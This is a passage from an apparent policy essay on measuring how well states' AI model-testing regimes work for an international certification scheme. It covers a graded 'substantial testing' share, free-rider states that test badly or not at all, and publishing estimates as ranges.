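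Outsiders tested nine of the ten models, or 90 percent, but only four, or 40 percent, went through testing that the assessors graded "substantial" or better. The 40 percent figure keeps much of the judgement of quality that a finding provides, and members can still add it up and track it from year to year. They can also use it to identify two different free riders, C, which tests its models badly, and D, which doesn't test them at all.

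C's figure of ten tester-days is a reason for the assessors to examine its test files, and they would base the grade on those files. The figure doesn't prove that C's tests are bad, because a small expert team might do a lot in that time. If the assessors graded by tester-days alone, C could hire more people to run easy tests. The assessors could reasonably set a minimum below which no regime passes, but a regime above the minimum should still have to show that its tests find real faults.

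Some inputs will be estimates, and states should publish them as ranges. METR's estimate of 1.9 would have been misleading without its range of 1.1 to 2.9. The assessors will also need to update their criteria as models improve, and the 40 percent figure could then fall even if no state had done worse. To avoid confusion, they could publish the result under both the old and new criteria for a year.

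Trager and colleagues suggest that a few states could start a certification scheme and admit others later. A mixed scheme could begin the same way, with the countries that host frontier developers and some of their largest customers. D would appear in the table even if it refused to join, because anyone can count the models its developers release.
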